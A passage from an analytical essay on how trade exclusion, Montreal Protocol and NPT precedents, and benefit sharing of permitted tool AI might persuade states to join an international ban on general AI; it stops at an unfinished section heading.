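The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans, has a condition of this kind. It took effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of these chemicals, had ratified it. It also bans members from trading them with non-members, so a country outside would have fewer places to buy or sell them as membership grew.

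Barrett modelled this trade ban in 1997 and found that it created a tipping point. Barrett and Dannenberg also cite a 2015 study of countries' actual decisions by the economist Ulrich Wagner, which found that the trade restriction made early adoption by some countries cause others to adopt the treaty.

The treaty also made joining easier for developing countries. It gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay the additional costs of switching to other chemicals. The fund began with $160 million for three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. Both had held out for financial help, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every UN member state had ratified the treaty. Because the members used exclusion and payment together, universal membership does not show how much each contributed. The trade ban probably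 mattered most to countries that depended on imports, and the fund to large countries that could have made their own CFCs.

The comparison with AI is weakest on substitutes. Chemical companies developed replacements for CFCs, so a country that joined could still have refrigerators, and it gave up less as the replacements improved. In Barrett and Dannenberg's terms, F fell over time. Tool AI could replace general AI for some purposes, such as translation or parts of drug discovery, but not a system able to do almost any intellectual work. It would also be a poor substitute for a government that wanted general AI for military superiority. F might even rise if research made general AI look closer or more valuable.

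Trade also mattered more for CFCs than it does for general AI. A country without CFC factories needed imports, and a country with them wanted export customers. A country outside the AI ban could build general AI mainly for use at home, and would lose little if nobody abroad bought it. Denying outsiders the chips they need is a closer parallel to the CFC trade ban than refusing to buy their AI.

### Certified jurisdictions and import bans

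*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan for applying trade exclusion to AI. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies. To qualify, a state would need laws that met international standards and a regulator able to enforce them. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified places, and could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to them. Poorer states could ask the organisation to monitor companies on their behalf, which would make membership cheap.

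The plan borrows from aviation and shipping. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards, and can stop a country's airlines from operating in the United States if its regulator falls short. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study which found that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. But governments may put such provisions mainly into treaties on subjects where agreement is easier, so the provisions may explain only part of that success.

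Trager and colleagues designed the scheme to regulate advanced AI, not to ban it. They suggest a regulatory threshold of 10^24 FLOP, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above that same level. A ban could use the same certification system with a stricter standard, but a government would have to give up much more to meet it.

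Trade threats may not be credible, because they also hurt the countries that carry them out. As an optional feature, Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a state to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Punishment would then happen by default, and members would have to act together to avoid it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key state left, others might follow, and that the departure of a few large markets could bring down the system.

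The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes the narrower measure of blocking imports of AI services developed in non-member countries. This would protect members' companies from foreign competitors that save money by neglecting safety. The team would combine it with access to members' computing clusters, technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly proposes that a coalition of democracies use "digital border measures" against AI agents that lack safety certification.

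Such a ban would be difficult to enforce. A customs officer can inspect a shipment of refrigerators, but people can reach a foreign AI service over the internet or download a model and run it at home. An officer also couldn't tell whether an engineer had used a forbidden model to design a car part. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Their broader rule, which covers any goods with uncertified AI in the supply chain, would hurt outsiders more. But if most companies in an advanced economy use AI, the rule would come close to banning all of that economy's exports.

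### Retaliation by a large outsider

The plans are least convincing if the United States or China stays out. Suppose a medium-sized country gains 10 units a year from foreign trade, 3 from trade with a large outsider and 7 from trade with members of the ban. It loses the 7 if it stays out, and loses the 3 if it joins and the outsider retaliates by ending all trade with it. Joining therefore leaves it 4 units better off in trade, and it will join if free riding is worth less than that. If the outsider accounts for half of its trade gains, the two losses are equal and exclusion gives it no reason to join.

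Banning an outsider's AI services would also hurt the members that imposed the ban. Nordhaus's tariffs leave the countries that impose them better off, partly at the expense of foreign exporters, but a ban on AI services brings in no revenue and deprives members' own hospitals and businesses of the product. The better the outsider's AI became, the harder these users would press their governments to lift the ban. A large outsider could wait for this pressure to build or add to it by withholding other goods.

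A leading state may need a better offer instead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a state's decision to join an AI treaty. As in Roussel and colleagues' model, the decision depends on the chance of winning, the value of winning and the risk of catastrophe. Under plausible assumptions, even a state with an 80 percent chance of winning might join. If it would not, the trailing state could offer it concessions.

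Trade exclusion becomes far more promising once both the United States and China are members. The MIRI team notes that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade and technology from one or both of them. A country outside the ban would then have few large markets left and could do little damage by retaliating. So trade exclusion looks better suited to extending a ban that the two rivals have already agreed on than to getting either of them to join.

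### Would trade law allow it?

Trager and colleagues argue that trade exclusion would, at least on first inspection, comply with WTO rules. WTO agreements let governments restrict trade when necessary to protect life or health, as long as the restriction is not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. Separate exceptions let a government take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The agreement on technical barriers to trade relies heavily on international standards, which the proposed AI organisation could supply. Trager and colleagues admit that lawyers dispute whether these agreements cover AI at all. They are also defending their own plan, and no WTO panel has ruled on one like it.

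A restriction that relied on the life-and-health exception might have to pass the WTO's necessity test, which depends on how important the protected interest is, how much the measure contributes to protecting it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is available. Preventing human extinction should qualify as important enough, but the measure's contribution would be harder to show. A ban on every AI service from a non-member would cover harmless translation software along with dangerous systems, and it would contribute to safety indirectly, through pressure on the foreign government. Members could make a stronger case if they exempted outsiders that accepted inspection and observed the limits without signing. The Montreal Protocol makes a similar exception for non-members that comply with its rules.

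Nordhaus thought that a uniform tariff on all goods would conflict with existing law, and he preferred changing the law openly to stretching an exception to cover the tariff. Supporters of an AI ban would have to choose between a restriction limited to AI services, which is easier to defend in court but costs an outsider little, and a tariff on everything the outsider sells, which would cost it far more but probably require new law. Agreement among many countries would help in either case, because Barrett and Dannenberg read past rulings as a sign that the WTO would look more favourably on multilateral measures than on unilateral ones.

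## The nuclear bargain: peaceful technology in return for giving up weapons

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) promised benefits to the states that joined, whereas import bans and tariffs make it costly to stay outside an agreement. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia (originally the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty now has 191 members and a record of more than fifty years, so it is probably the best test we have of whether shared civilian technology can persuade states to give up a military one.

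### What the treaty promised

Three articles of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), offer something in return for restraint.

Article IV protects a state's "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as the state keeps its promise not to seek weapons. Members also agree to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Members that can help others develop nuclear energy are to do so, with regard for the needs of poorer regions.

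Article V covers peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers in the 1960s hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. A device for digging a canal is also a bomb, so non-nuclear members could not have their own. Nuclear-weapon states would instead share the benefits with them, charging as little as possible and nothing for research and development.

Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline.

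Article IV promises nuclear trade to members, but nothing in the treaty reserves that trade for them. Article III lets members sell nuclear fuel and equipment to any non-nuclear state, as long as the IAEA can inspect how the buyer uses those items. A country could therefore refuse to join, keep its other facilities closed to inspectors and still buy reactors abroad. As written, the promise gave members little reason to stay.

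Leaving is also fairly easy. A member can withdraw on three months' notice by citing its supreme interests, and it does not have to give up any technology, unlike a state leaving MIRI's draft ban.

### How the promises got into the text

The first proposals for a nonproliferation treaty offered states nothing in exchange for giving up nuclear weapons. Ireland began the campaign at the United Nations in 1958, and its foreign minister argued that every state would be safer if fewer had the bomb, because accidental wars and wars started by small powers would be less likely. Non-nuclear states would also save the cost of building weapons. Sokolski, in *What Does the History of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Tell Us*, describes how this view lost support as American and Soviet arsenals kept growing and some strategists argued that even a small arsenal could protect a weak country from a strong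 one. In the early 1960s the UN Secretary-General asked governments on what conditions they would renounce nuclear weapons, and 62 replied. By 1965, in Sokolski's account, participants in the debate assumed that states had a right to the bomb and discussed only what they should get for not exercising it.

India complained that the treaty would reward China for testing a bomb in 1964 by leaving it unrestricted, while India, which had held back, would face every restriction. India and Brazil insisted on a right to peaceful nuclear explosives. This may have been partly cover for weapons programmes, since both were keeping a weapons option open. But the United States had itself been promoting such explosions for years, and Nigeria, Mexico and Ethiopia, which had no nuclear programmes, made similar demands. Nigeria suggested that an international organisation supply the explosives. West Germany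 and Japan worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets or slow their work on advanced reactors.

The drafters responded with Articles IV and V, and with a promise that inspections would not hamper economic development. But when Spain and Mexico proposed requiring the nuclear powers to supply civilian technology, the other negotiators rejected the proposal. Sokolski suggests they may have done so because they knew some civilian technology was too close to bomb-making to share with everybody.

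Non-nuclear states did win one way to press for disarmament. The treaty would last 25 years, and its members would then vote on whether to extend it. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and so gave up the threat of letting it expire.

### Was it really an exchange?

In a 2014 article on American policy during the negotiations, Dane Swango disputed the view, common among diplomats, that the treaty was a grand bargain. Swango argued that if the treaty had been a trade of technology for restraint, the negotiators should have shared an understanding that they were making one, and the diplomatic documents show no such understanding. The United States was also unwilling to use its nuclear fuel supplies to force any country to join.

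O'Mahoney (2020), in *The smiling Buddha effect*, replies that suppliers did make the trade, but only later. In 1969 President Nixon ordered that there be no "arm twisting" of states that had not ratified the treaty. He and Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, secretly told Japan that they did not want it to ratify, because they wanted to keep China unsure of Japan's intentions. In May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. Five days later Kissinger announced a review of American policy on the treaty.

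The United States then let Italy and Japan believe that their future supplies of nuclear fuel and technology depended on ratification. Canada explicitly made uranium for Italy and reactors for South Korea conditional on ratification. Italy and South Korea ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976. O'Mahoney considers this pressure crucial, though not the only cause. Japan, for instance, was also negotiating with the IAEA over inspections.

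Swango and O'Mahoney may both be right, because Swango's evidence concerns what governments intended when they wrote the treaty, and O'Mahoney's concerns what suppliers did after a shock six years later. The later period is more useful to anyone designing an AI ban, because it shows that a vague treaty promise became a real inducement once particular suppliers were willing to withhold something. It also shows how much the inducement depends on that willingness, since the United States had the same fuel to withhold in 1969 as in 1975.

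O'Mahoney suggests that Canada could be harsher because the United States had far more extensive alliances to protect, and so more to lose in a quarrel.

Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, reaches a similar conclusion from case studies of governments deciding whether to join non-proliferation agreements. After 1974, most major nuclear suppliers made their help conditional on joining, and Gibbons finds that this was an effective way to persuade states to join.

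These cases show states joining the treaty, but a state that has joined may still cheat. South Korea kept trying to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after it ratified, and dropped the plan in 1976 only under American pressure. The choice of cases also makes the method look more effective than it is. Fred Ikle, who ran the US arms control agency, told Kissinger in August 1974 that the idea was to target Japan and Italy because they were already close to a decision. Not every ratification of the period belongs among these cases, either. *The Smiling Buddha effect* reports that the parliaments of West Germany and the Netherlands had approved the treaty before India's test, although several historians credit American pressure for those two as well.

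### The danger of giving the technology away

Civilian nuclear help can also bring a country closer to a bomb. In 1955 Canada agreed to supply India with a 40-megawatt research reactor, and the United States then supplied 21 tons of heavy water to run it. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the reactor's design was ideal for making weapons-grade plutonium. India used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear explosion.

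In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether this was typical, using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they later faced a security threat. Fuhrmann argues that civilian projects leave behind trained people and useful materials, which make a weapons programme cheaper and more likely to succeed.

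That study covers deals between pairs of countries, while *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow 2014) covers the IAEA's Technical Cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear help and a central part of what members get in return for restraint. Using data on projects since 1972, Brown and Kaplow found that states receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle (the mining, enrichment and reprocessing of fuel) were significantly more likely to pursue weapons. This is a problem for defenders of the bargain, because the help came from the same agency that inspects members' facilities.

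Hymans (2011) argues the opposite, that civilian cooperation may often have slowed weapons programmes by drawing talent away from them. Contact with foreign laboratories gave scientists in developing countries more independence and a chance to emigrate. The main case is Yugoslavia under Tito. One country cannot overturn a pattern across many, but Yugoslavia shows that assistance need not have the same effect everywhere.

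Gibbons and Fuhrmann can both be right, because Gibbons measures whether the offer of technology brings states into treaties and Fuhrmann measures what states do once they have the technology. The same offer could easily bring a country under inspection and also give it the knowledge to cheat. Brown and Kaplow's result suggests that the kind of help matters, since a reactor that runs on imported fuel is less useful for making a bomb than training in how to produce the fuel. The corresponding choice in an AI ban is between giving a country the results of permitted systems and giving it the hardware and skills to train its own.

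Another of Fuhrmann's 2009 studies found that NPT members were, on average, no more likely than other countries to receive civilian nuclear technology, and by some measures were less likely to sign a cooperation agreement with a supplier. This casts doubt on whether the treaty delivered its benefit at all. O'Mahoney objects that membership clearly did matter in the Italian, Japanese and South Korean cases. Both findings may hold, since an average over many countries and decades could hide a few cases of strong pressure. If so, the inducement worked on a handful of important states at a particular moment and did little for most members.

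### Did membership keep states from seeking the bomb?

Researchers have also tried to measure the effect of the whole treaty, and they disagree. Of 13 statistical studies, six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute.

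The main difficulty is selection. Governments choose whether to join, and those with no interest in the bomb have the least reason to refuse. Suppose that 80 states have little interest in nuclear weapons and a 1 percent chance of pursuing them in any year, while another 20 are keen and have a 10 percent chance. If 76 of the first group and four of the second join a treaty that has no effect, members will pursue weapons at a rate of about 1.5 percent a year and non-members at 8.2 percent. Comparing the two rates would wrongly suggest that the treaty had cut the risk by more than four-fifths.

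Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, given its circumstances, and then compared members with non-members that looked very similar on this and other measures. In the invented example, this would mean comparing keen states only with other keen states, which would remove the false effect. A large effect remained in the real data. The estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it.

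The correction works only if researchers can tell which states want the bomb. Governments that want it have good reason to hide it, and weapons programmes are so secret that historians still argue over when some of them began. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences between the two groups would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS calls their answer the most credible statistical one so far but doubts that anyone can fully settle the question.

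Selection also affects the studies of assistance, but there it makes the inducement look worse. A government already thinking about a bomb has an extra reason to ask for reactors and training. Some of the weapons programmes that followed civilian help would have started anyway, so help may have caused fewer of them than the figures suggest.

Even if Fuhrmann and Lupu are right, their 5.5-point gap is the combined effect of everything that comes with membership: inspections, the threat of sanctions, confidence that neighbours are also abstaining, and access to technology. Nobody has isolated how much of the gap is due to Article IV. That share could be small, and the studies of assistance give some reason to think that certain kinds of help undermined the treaty's purpose.

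### The superpowers' part

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the treaty owed much to an interest shared by the United States and the Soviet Union. As Miller (2015) summarises the argument, each wanted to keep its influence over its allies, and an ally with its own bomb would need its protector less. They could both preserve their positions by working together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Some states joined only after explicit threats or offers of benefits beyond those in the treaty.

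The history fits this theory of superpower collusion fairly well. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts how the United States renewed its promises to defend allies that stayed non-nuclear, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within the Warsaw Pact. But by O'Mahoney's account, Canada, which was neither a superpower nor a nuclear power, got South Korea to ratify. Nixon's secret message to Japan is also hard to reconcile with a steady policy of collusion. Miller prefers to explain American policy by China's 1964 test, which made officials afraid that each new nuclear state would push its neighbours to follow.

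All these accounts give powerful governments a larger role than the text of Article IV suggests. If they are right, an AI ban that copied the NPT's promises but lacked two leading powers willing to press reluctant states would probably have fewer members and weaker compliance.

### How the offer changed

No non-nuclear member ever obtained a peaceful explosion under Article V. The few countries that had experimented with such explosions stopped, and Sokolski notes that hardly anyone still expects an economic benefit from them. The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* of 1996, which has not taken effect, would forbid all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones.

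The NPT's promise to share peaceful nuclear explosions, one of its three promises, went unfulfilled with little harm to the treaty. The explosions had turned out to be nearly worthless, so member states lost little when nobody provided them, and countries outside the treaty stopped minding that it would deny them the devices. Brazil and Argentina had originally rejected the NPT over that denial, but both later renounced peaceful explosives and joined. It would take unusual luck for an AI ban's failed promises and its main temptation to lose their value together.

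Article IV changed in a more complicated way. In 1974 exporting countries issued a "trigger list" of items that they would sell only under IAEA inspection. They also began meeting privately in London, forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports. The group urged restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, even to NPT members. In 1992 it agreed to sell reactors and fuel to non-nuclear states only if they opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection. In practice this excluded nearly every country that had stayed outside the NPT.

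Many developing countries saw the restrictions as a breach of the promise of the fullest possible exchange. Yet the restrictions may have increased the reward for membership, which depends on the difference between what members and outsiders can get. Suppose that before the restrictions, access to nuclear trade was worth 10 units a year to a member and 8 to an outsider. If the restrictions cut these values to 8 and 2, members are worse off, but the advantage of membership triples from 2 units to 6.

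India stayed outside the treaty, and after 1974 the global nuclear trade regime "quarantined" it, in the words of the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. Further tests in 1998 deepened its isolation. In 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the 1992 rule. India agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspection and to continue its voluntary halt to testing. It kept its weapons and military facilities, and still did not join the treaty.

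Critics warned during negotiations over the deal that imported fuel for power stations would free India's own uranium for bombs. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) estimated that India could go from making six to ten weapons a year to making 30. It also asked what Japan, which had signed the treaty, would conclude from seeing India rewarded for refusing to sign. Both fears now look exaggerated, since India has added far fewer than 30 weapons a year and Japan is still a member.

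The exemption did less damage than it might have because it came so late. By 2008 only India, Pakistan and Israel had never joined, so there were few other holdouts to encourage. India had also waited 34 years. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, losing a fixed benefit for 34 years is 97 percent as bad as losing it permanently, so India's experience alone should not tempt many governments. But if the next holdout expects suppliers to give in after ten years, its expected loss falls to 65 percent of the permanent one. An AI ban would be more exposed to this problem in its early years, when many states would still be deciding whether to join and could watch how members treated the first large country that refused.

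### The treaty in 2026

Members review the treaty every five years. The latest conference, in New York, ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The immediate cause was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on keeping the sentence, while Iran refused to accept it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that disputes over a single region also prevented agreement in 2015 and 2022, and concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional issues.

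Disagreement over Article VI may be more serious, because a regional dispute can end, while the nuclear powers have shown little sign of moving towards disarmament. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, has expired. The United States criticised China's build-up in its opening statement in New York, and China replied that the Americans were trying to shift their own responsibilities onto others. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states still worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The passages that disappeared or became weaker included those on no first use of nuclear weapons, on a successor to New START, and on the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. That principle was the main assurance left to non-nuclear states after they gave up the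 power to let the treaty expire.

Conference president Do Hung Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the nuclear powers not to assume that other states would go on keeping their promises if the nuclear powers did not keep theirs. She also pointed out that every legal obligation in the treaty remains in force. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The next conference is due in 2031.

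Despite these complaints, North Korea is the only state to have withdrawn from the treaty. According to the CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has managed to build nuclear weapons while it was under the treaty and its inspections. Members have stayed although one promised benefit vanished, suppliers restricted another and the nuclear powers left the third unfulfilled. The likeliest explanation is that most of them never wanted the bomb much, or relied on an ally's protection, or thought that leaving would alarm their neighbours and invite sanctions. Civilian technology may have helped a little, particularly with countries that imported their fuel, but it is unlikely to have been the main reason they stayed.

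### Where the comparison with AI fails

The five nuclear-weapon states kept their weapons. This left the other members with a lasting grievance, but it also gave the treaty powerful supporters, since each of the five benefits when nobody else gets the bomb. A ban on general AI would bind every country, including the United States and China. That is fairer, and other governments might accept it more easily. But the two leading powers would have no exclusive advantage to protect, and they would have to give up something themselves before asking others to do the same.

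Article VI is the only part of the NPT that requires anything similar of the leaders. The nuclear powers have cut their arsenals from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today, but mostly through separate agreements between Washington and Moscow and by retiring weapons they no longer needed. None of the five has disarmed. So the NPT's long record of compliance comes almost entirely from states that did not have the technology when they signed. That record is relevant to most countries that would join an AI ban, but much less relevant to the two closest to building what the ban would prohibit.

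An AI ban would also have to succeed more often than nuclear nonproliferation has. In 1974 the CIA predicted that ten more countries had the potential and the incentive to go nuclear. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did, and most people would call that a success. For an AI ban, a single failure could defeat its purpose.

Trager and colleagues, who proposed the certification scheme for civilian AI described earlier, see no clear case in which major powers gave up a powerful military technology that had no substitute. South Africa dismantled its six warheads, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil in return for economic and security assistance, but none of these was a major power. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did renounce biological weapons in 1972, but they all had nuclear weapons to fall back on, and the Soviet Union secretly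 expanded its biological programme after signing.

This record is short, and it may be a poor guide to a technology that nobody has yet built. Governments find it easier to forgo a weapon they have never had than to destroy one they rely on, which is a reason to agree on a ban early. Fear of losing control of general AI would also give governments a reason for restraint that the nuclear powers never had, since a nuclear arsenal mainly threatens other people. But a government could lose that fear if its engineers persuaded it that they had solved the problem of control.

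## Benefit sharing: what permitted tool AI could offer members

A ban on general AI could offer its members access to the AI that stays legal, much as the nuclear treaty offered its members civilian technology. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) uses the term benefit sharing for any effort to help more countries gain from AI, or gain sooner.

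Governments and institutions favour benefit sharing for different reasons. Some want faster growth in poorer countries, or want those countries to develop their own AI instead of depending on foreign companies. Others want influence over other states, which is the motive most relevant to a treaty, because a government that shares AI for influence will want to attach conditions. Dennis and colleagues suggest that access could depend on taking part in international safety agreements. They mostly assume that AI will keep advancing, and do not propose a ban.

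### Resources, access and money

A provider can share the resources used to develop AI: computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. Local developers benefit first, and everyone else does later if the developers build something useful. States could pool computing power, much as European countries pool equipment for particle physics at CERN, or they could subsidise cloud computing. A country keeps the chips it has received if it falls out with the provider, but a cloud provider can cut off access at once. A provider can't take back the skills it has taught, although the people who learned them may emigrate. In 2022, only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there.

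Dennis and colleagues point out that these resources are worth much less separately. Chips and engineers, for example, are each of little use to a country without the other. A generous provider would therefore supply several resources together, which is awkward for a ban because a country needs the same combination to build general AI.

A provider can instead share access to finished systems. It might offer an application, or an application programming interface (API) that lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's servers. It might also publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Users benefit directly if they can afford access, but in January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month, at least a fifth of average monthly income in low-income countries.

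Providers can easily withdraw applications and APIs, and companies already exclude whole countries from them. ChatGPT has been unavailable in China, Russia, Iran and several other states, though people can often get round such blocks with software that hides their location. Once weights are published, the provider can neither recall them nor choose who uses them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an arrangement in between, in which a licensed company in each participating country would receive the model and serve local users. This would give the recipient country more control, but the provider might be unable to recover the weights held there.

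The last option is to share the money that companies earn from AI. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, which might be set at a noticeable fraction of world output. Governments could also tax AI profits and spend the money on foreign aid, or set up an international fund that owns shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends. Recipients can spend money on whatever they need most, but rich countries have a poor record of giving it. In 2023, only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 percent of national income. A ban would also leave less money to share, because companies limited to tool AI would be much less likely to reach a windfall threshold.

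The table compares these options. The answers are rough, and they depend on how well members enforce the treaty.

| What the provider shares | Who gains first | Can the provider withdraw it? | Can members exclude outsiders? | Does it bring the recipient closer to general AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Governments and local developers | Hardly, once delivered | Yes, with export controls | Yes, a great deal |
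| Cloud computing | Local developers | Yes, at once | Yes | Yes, unless somebody monitors its use |
| Training and know-how | Researchers and engineers | No | Only partly, because people move | Yes |
| Public data sets | Local developers | No | No | A little |
| Applications and APIs | Users and businesses | Yes, at once | Mostly | Little for narrow tools, more for general models |
| Open-weight models | Anyone with suitable hardware | No | No | Depends on the model |
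| Money | Governments or households | Future payments only | Yes | Only if the recipient spends it on AI development |

Cloud computing and API access seem best suited to keeping a member in the ban, because the provider can cut off access after a breach. Recipients also have the most reason to distrust these benefits, since the provider could cut off access for any other reason too.

### Proposals for a ban and for regulated development

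*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes three commitments for a group of states led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe systems, and stop non-members from undercutting either effort, mainly by controlling exports of chips and cloud computing. Benefit sharing would compensate states for the burden of regulation. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of advanced AI hardware and software.

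Recipients could choose from benefits that include subsidised access to the best models, help with adapting them, computing capacity reserved for running them, training and cash. O'Keefe warns that the benefits must be "robust to their defection", meaning that a recipient should not be able to leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights. That warning applies equally to a ban, but these benefits suit one less well, because O'Keefe was writing about regulated development, in which members would keep getting better models. Under a ban, the most advanced general models on offer would be roughly those that existed when it began.

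In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (2025), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues at Oxford define benefit sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with training, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. This framework, too, is a plan for spreading AI safely while development continues. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries*, a related article from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed mechanisms for the India AI Impact Summit.

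A main concern behind benefit sharing is that billions of people, especially in poorer countries, could miss out on AI's benefits. This concern is hard to reconcile with using AI as an inducement. If a poor country is given medical AI for reasons of fairness, its government's breach of a treaty is a weak reason to take it away.

The MIRI draft, by contrast, was written for a ban. Scher and colleagues would let members keep using AI chips under supervision, and compare this to the way countries may hold nuclear material if inspectors can check that its use is peaceful. Research on applications such as medical diagnosis, materials science and climate modelling is "permitted and encouraged". But the draft's articles on chips and research mostly give members permission to use AI, and do not require anyone to supply a poor member with chips or models. If inspectors cannot tell whether chips are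 doing forbidden work, the owner must switch them off, so a member that had obeyed every rule could still lose its computing power because inspection methods had fallen behind.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose banning advanced AI development everywhere except in one secure international facility. Narrow AI would stay legal elsewhere. The facility would begin with narrow systems for scientific problems and share breakthroughs, such as new medical treatments, with all members as an incentive to join. If it later built safe general AI, members would share the economic gains as well. A ban without such a facility could still offer members new medical treatments from narrow AI, but not the economic gains from general AI.

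### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Benefit sharing in the narrow sense leaves the balance of power between provider and recipient roughly unchanged, while power sharing alters it. Subsidised access to a medical AI system is clearly benefit sharing. Handing over the weights of a leading model, offensive military technology or a veto over AI development would be power sharing. The distinction is not sharp, because a very large payment that the provider cannot take back also makes the recipient more powerful.

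A state with a serious AI programme may insist on power as well as access. Suppose China stopped its programme in return for access to American models, while the United States continued its own. If the United States later cut off that access, it would have both the technology and the lead, and China would have stopped its programme for nothing. China could foresee this, so even a generous offer of access might not persuade it to stop.

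If both countries stop, the problem is smaller, but each still has to worry that the other is continuing in secret. Better medical AI would do little to compensate a government whose rival had built a superintelligence. Each would therefore want some control over the other's programme, such as a say in which training runs go ahead. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, mentions proposals under which members would jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. Finke expects that, without such a system, the main reason for great powers to comply would be the reputational damage from a violation, and material incentives would play only a minor part.

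Sharing power by sharing technology can backfire. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing AI technology narrows the gap between the leader and the laggard, which tempts the laggard into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Giving a rival the power to stop a project carries less of this risk than sharing technology, but it would be a major concession for a government that regards AI as essential to its security.

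### Can tool AI pay for the ban?

For the many states without a serious AI programme, ordinary benefit sharing might be enough. The case for relying on tool AI has four premises:

1. The permitted tools are valuable to the states that the ban needs to keep.
2. Members get the tools and outsiders do not.
3. The tools do not help anyone build general AI.
4. The value of the tools keeps pace with what members give up.

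The tools are likely to be valuable. AI has already helped scientists predict protein structures, and Dennis and colleagues expect gains in health care, education and farming. The MIRI draft would also let members keep running existing general models, which can do far more than most narrow tools.

The value of tool AI would vary greatly between members, however. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37 percent of people were online in 2023. For countries with poor access, the offer would have to include cables, electricity and affordable devices. These are useful and carry little risk, but a provider cannot easily take back a cable after a member breaches the ban.

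Even if all four premises held for most states, tool AI would do little to keep the two leading rivals, the United States and China, in the ban. These two countries make the best tools themselves, so nobody else can reward them with access or punish them by withholding it. At most, other members could stop buying from their companies.

### Would outsiders get the tools anyway?

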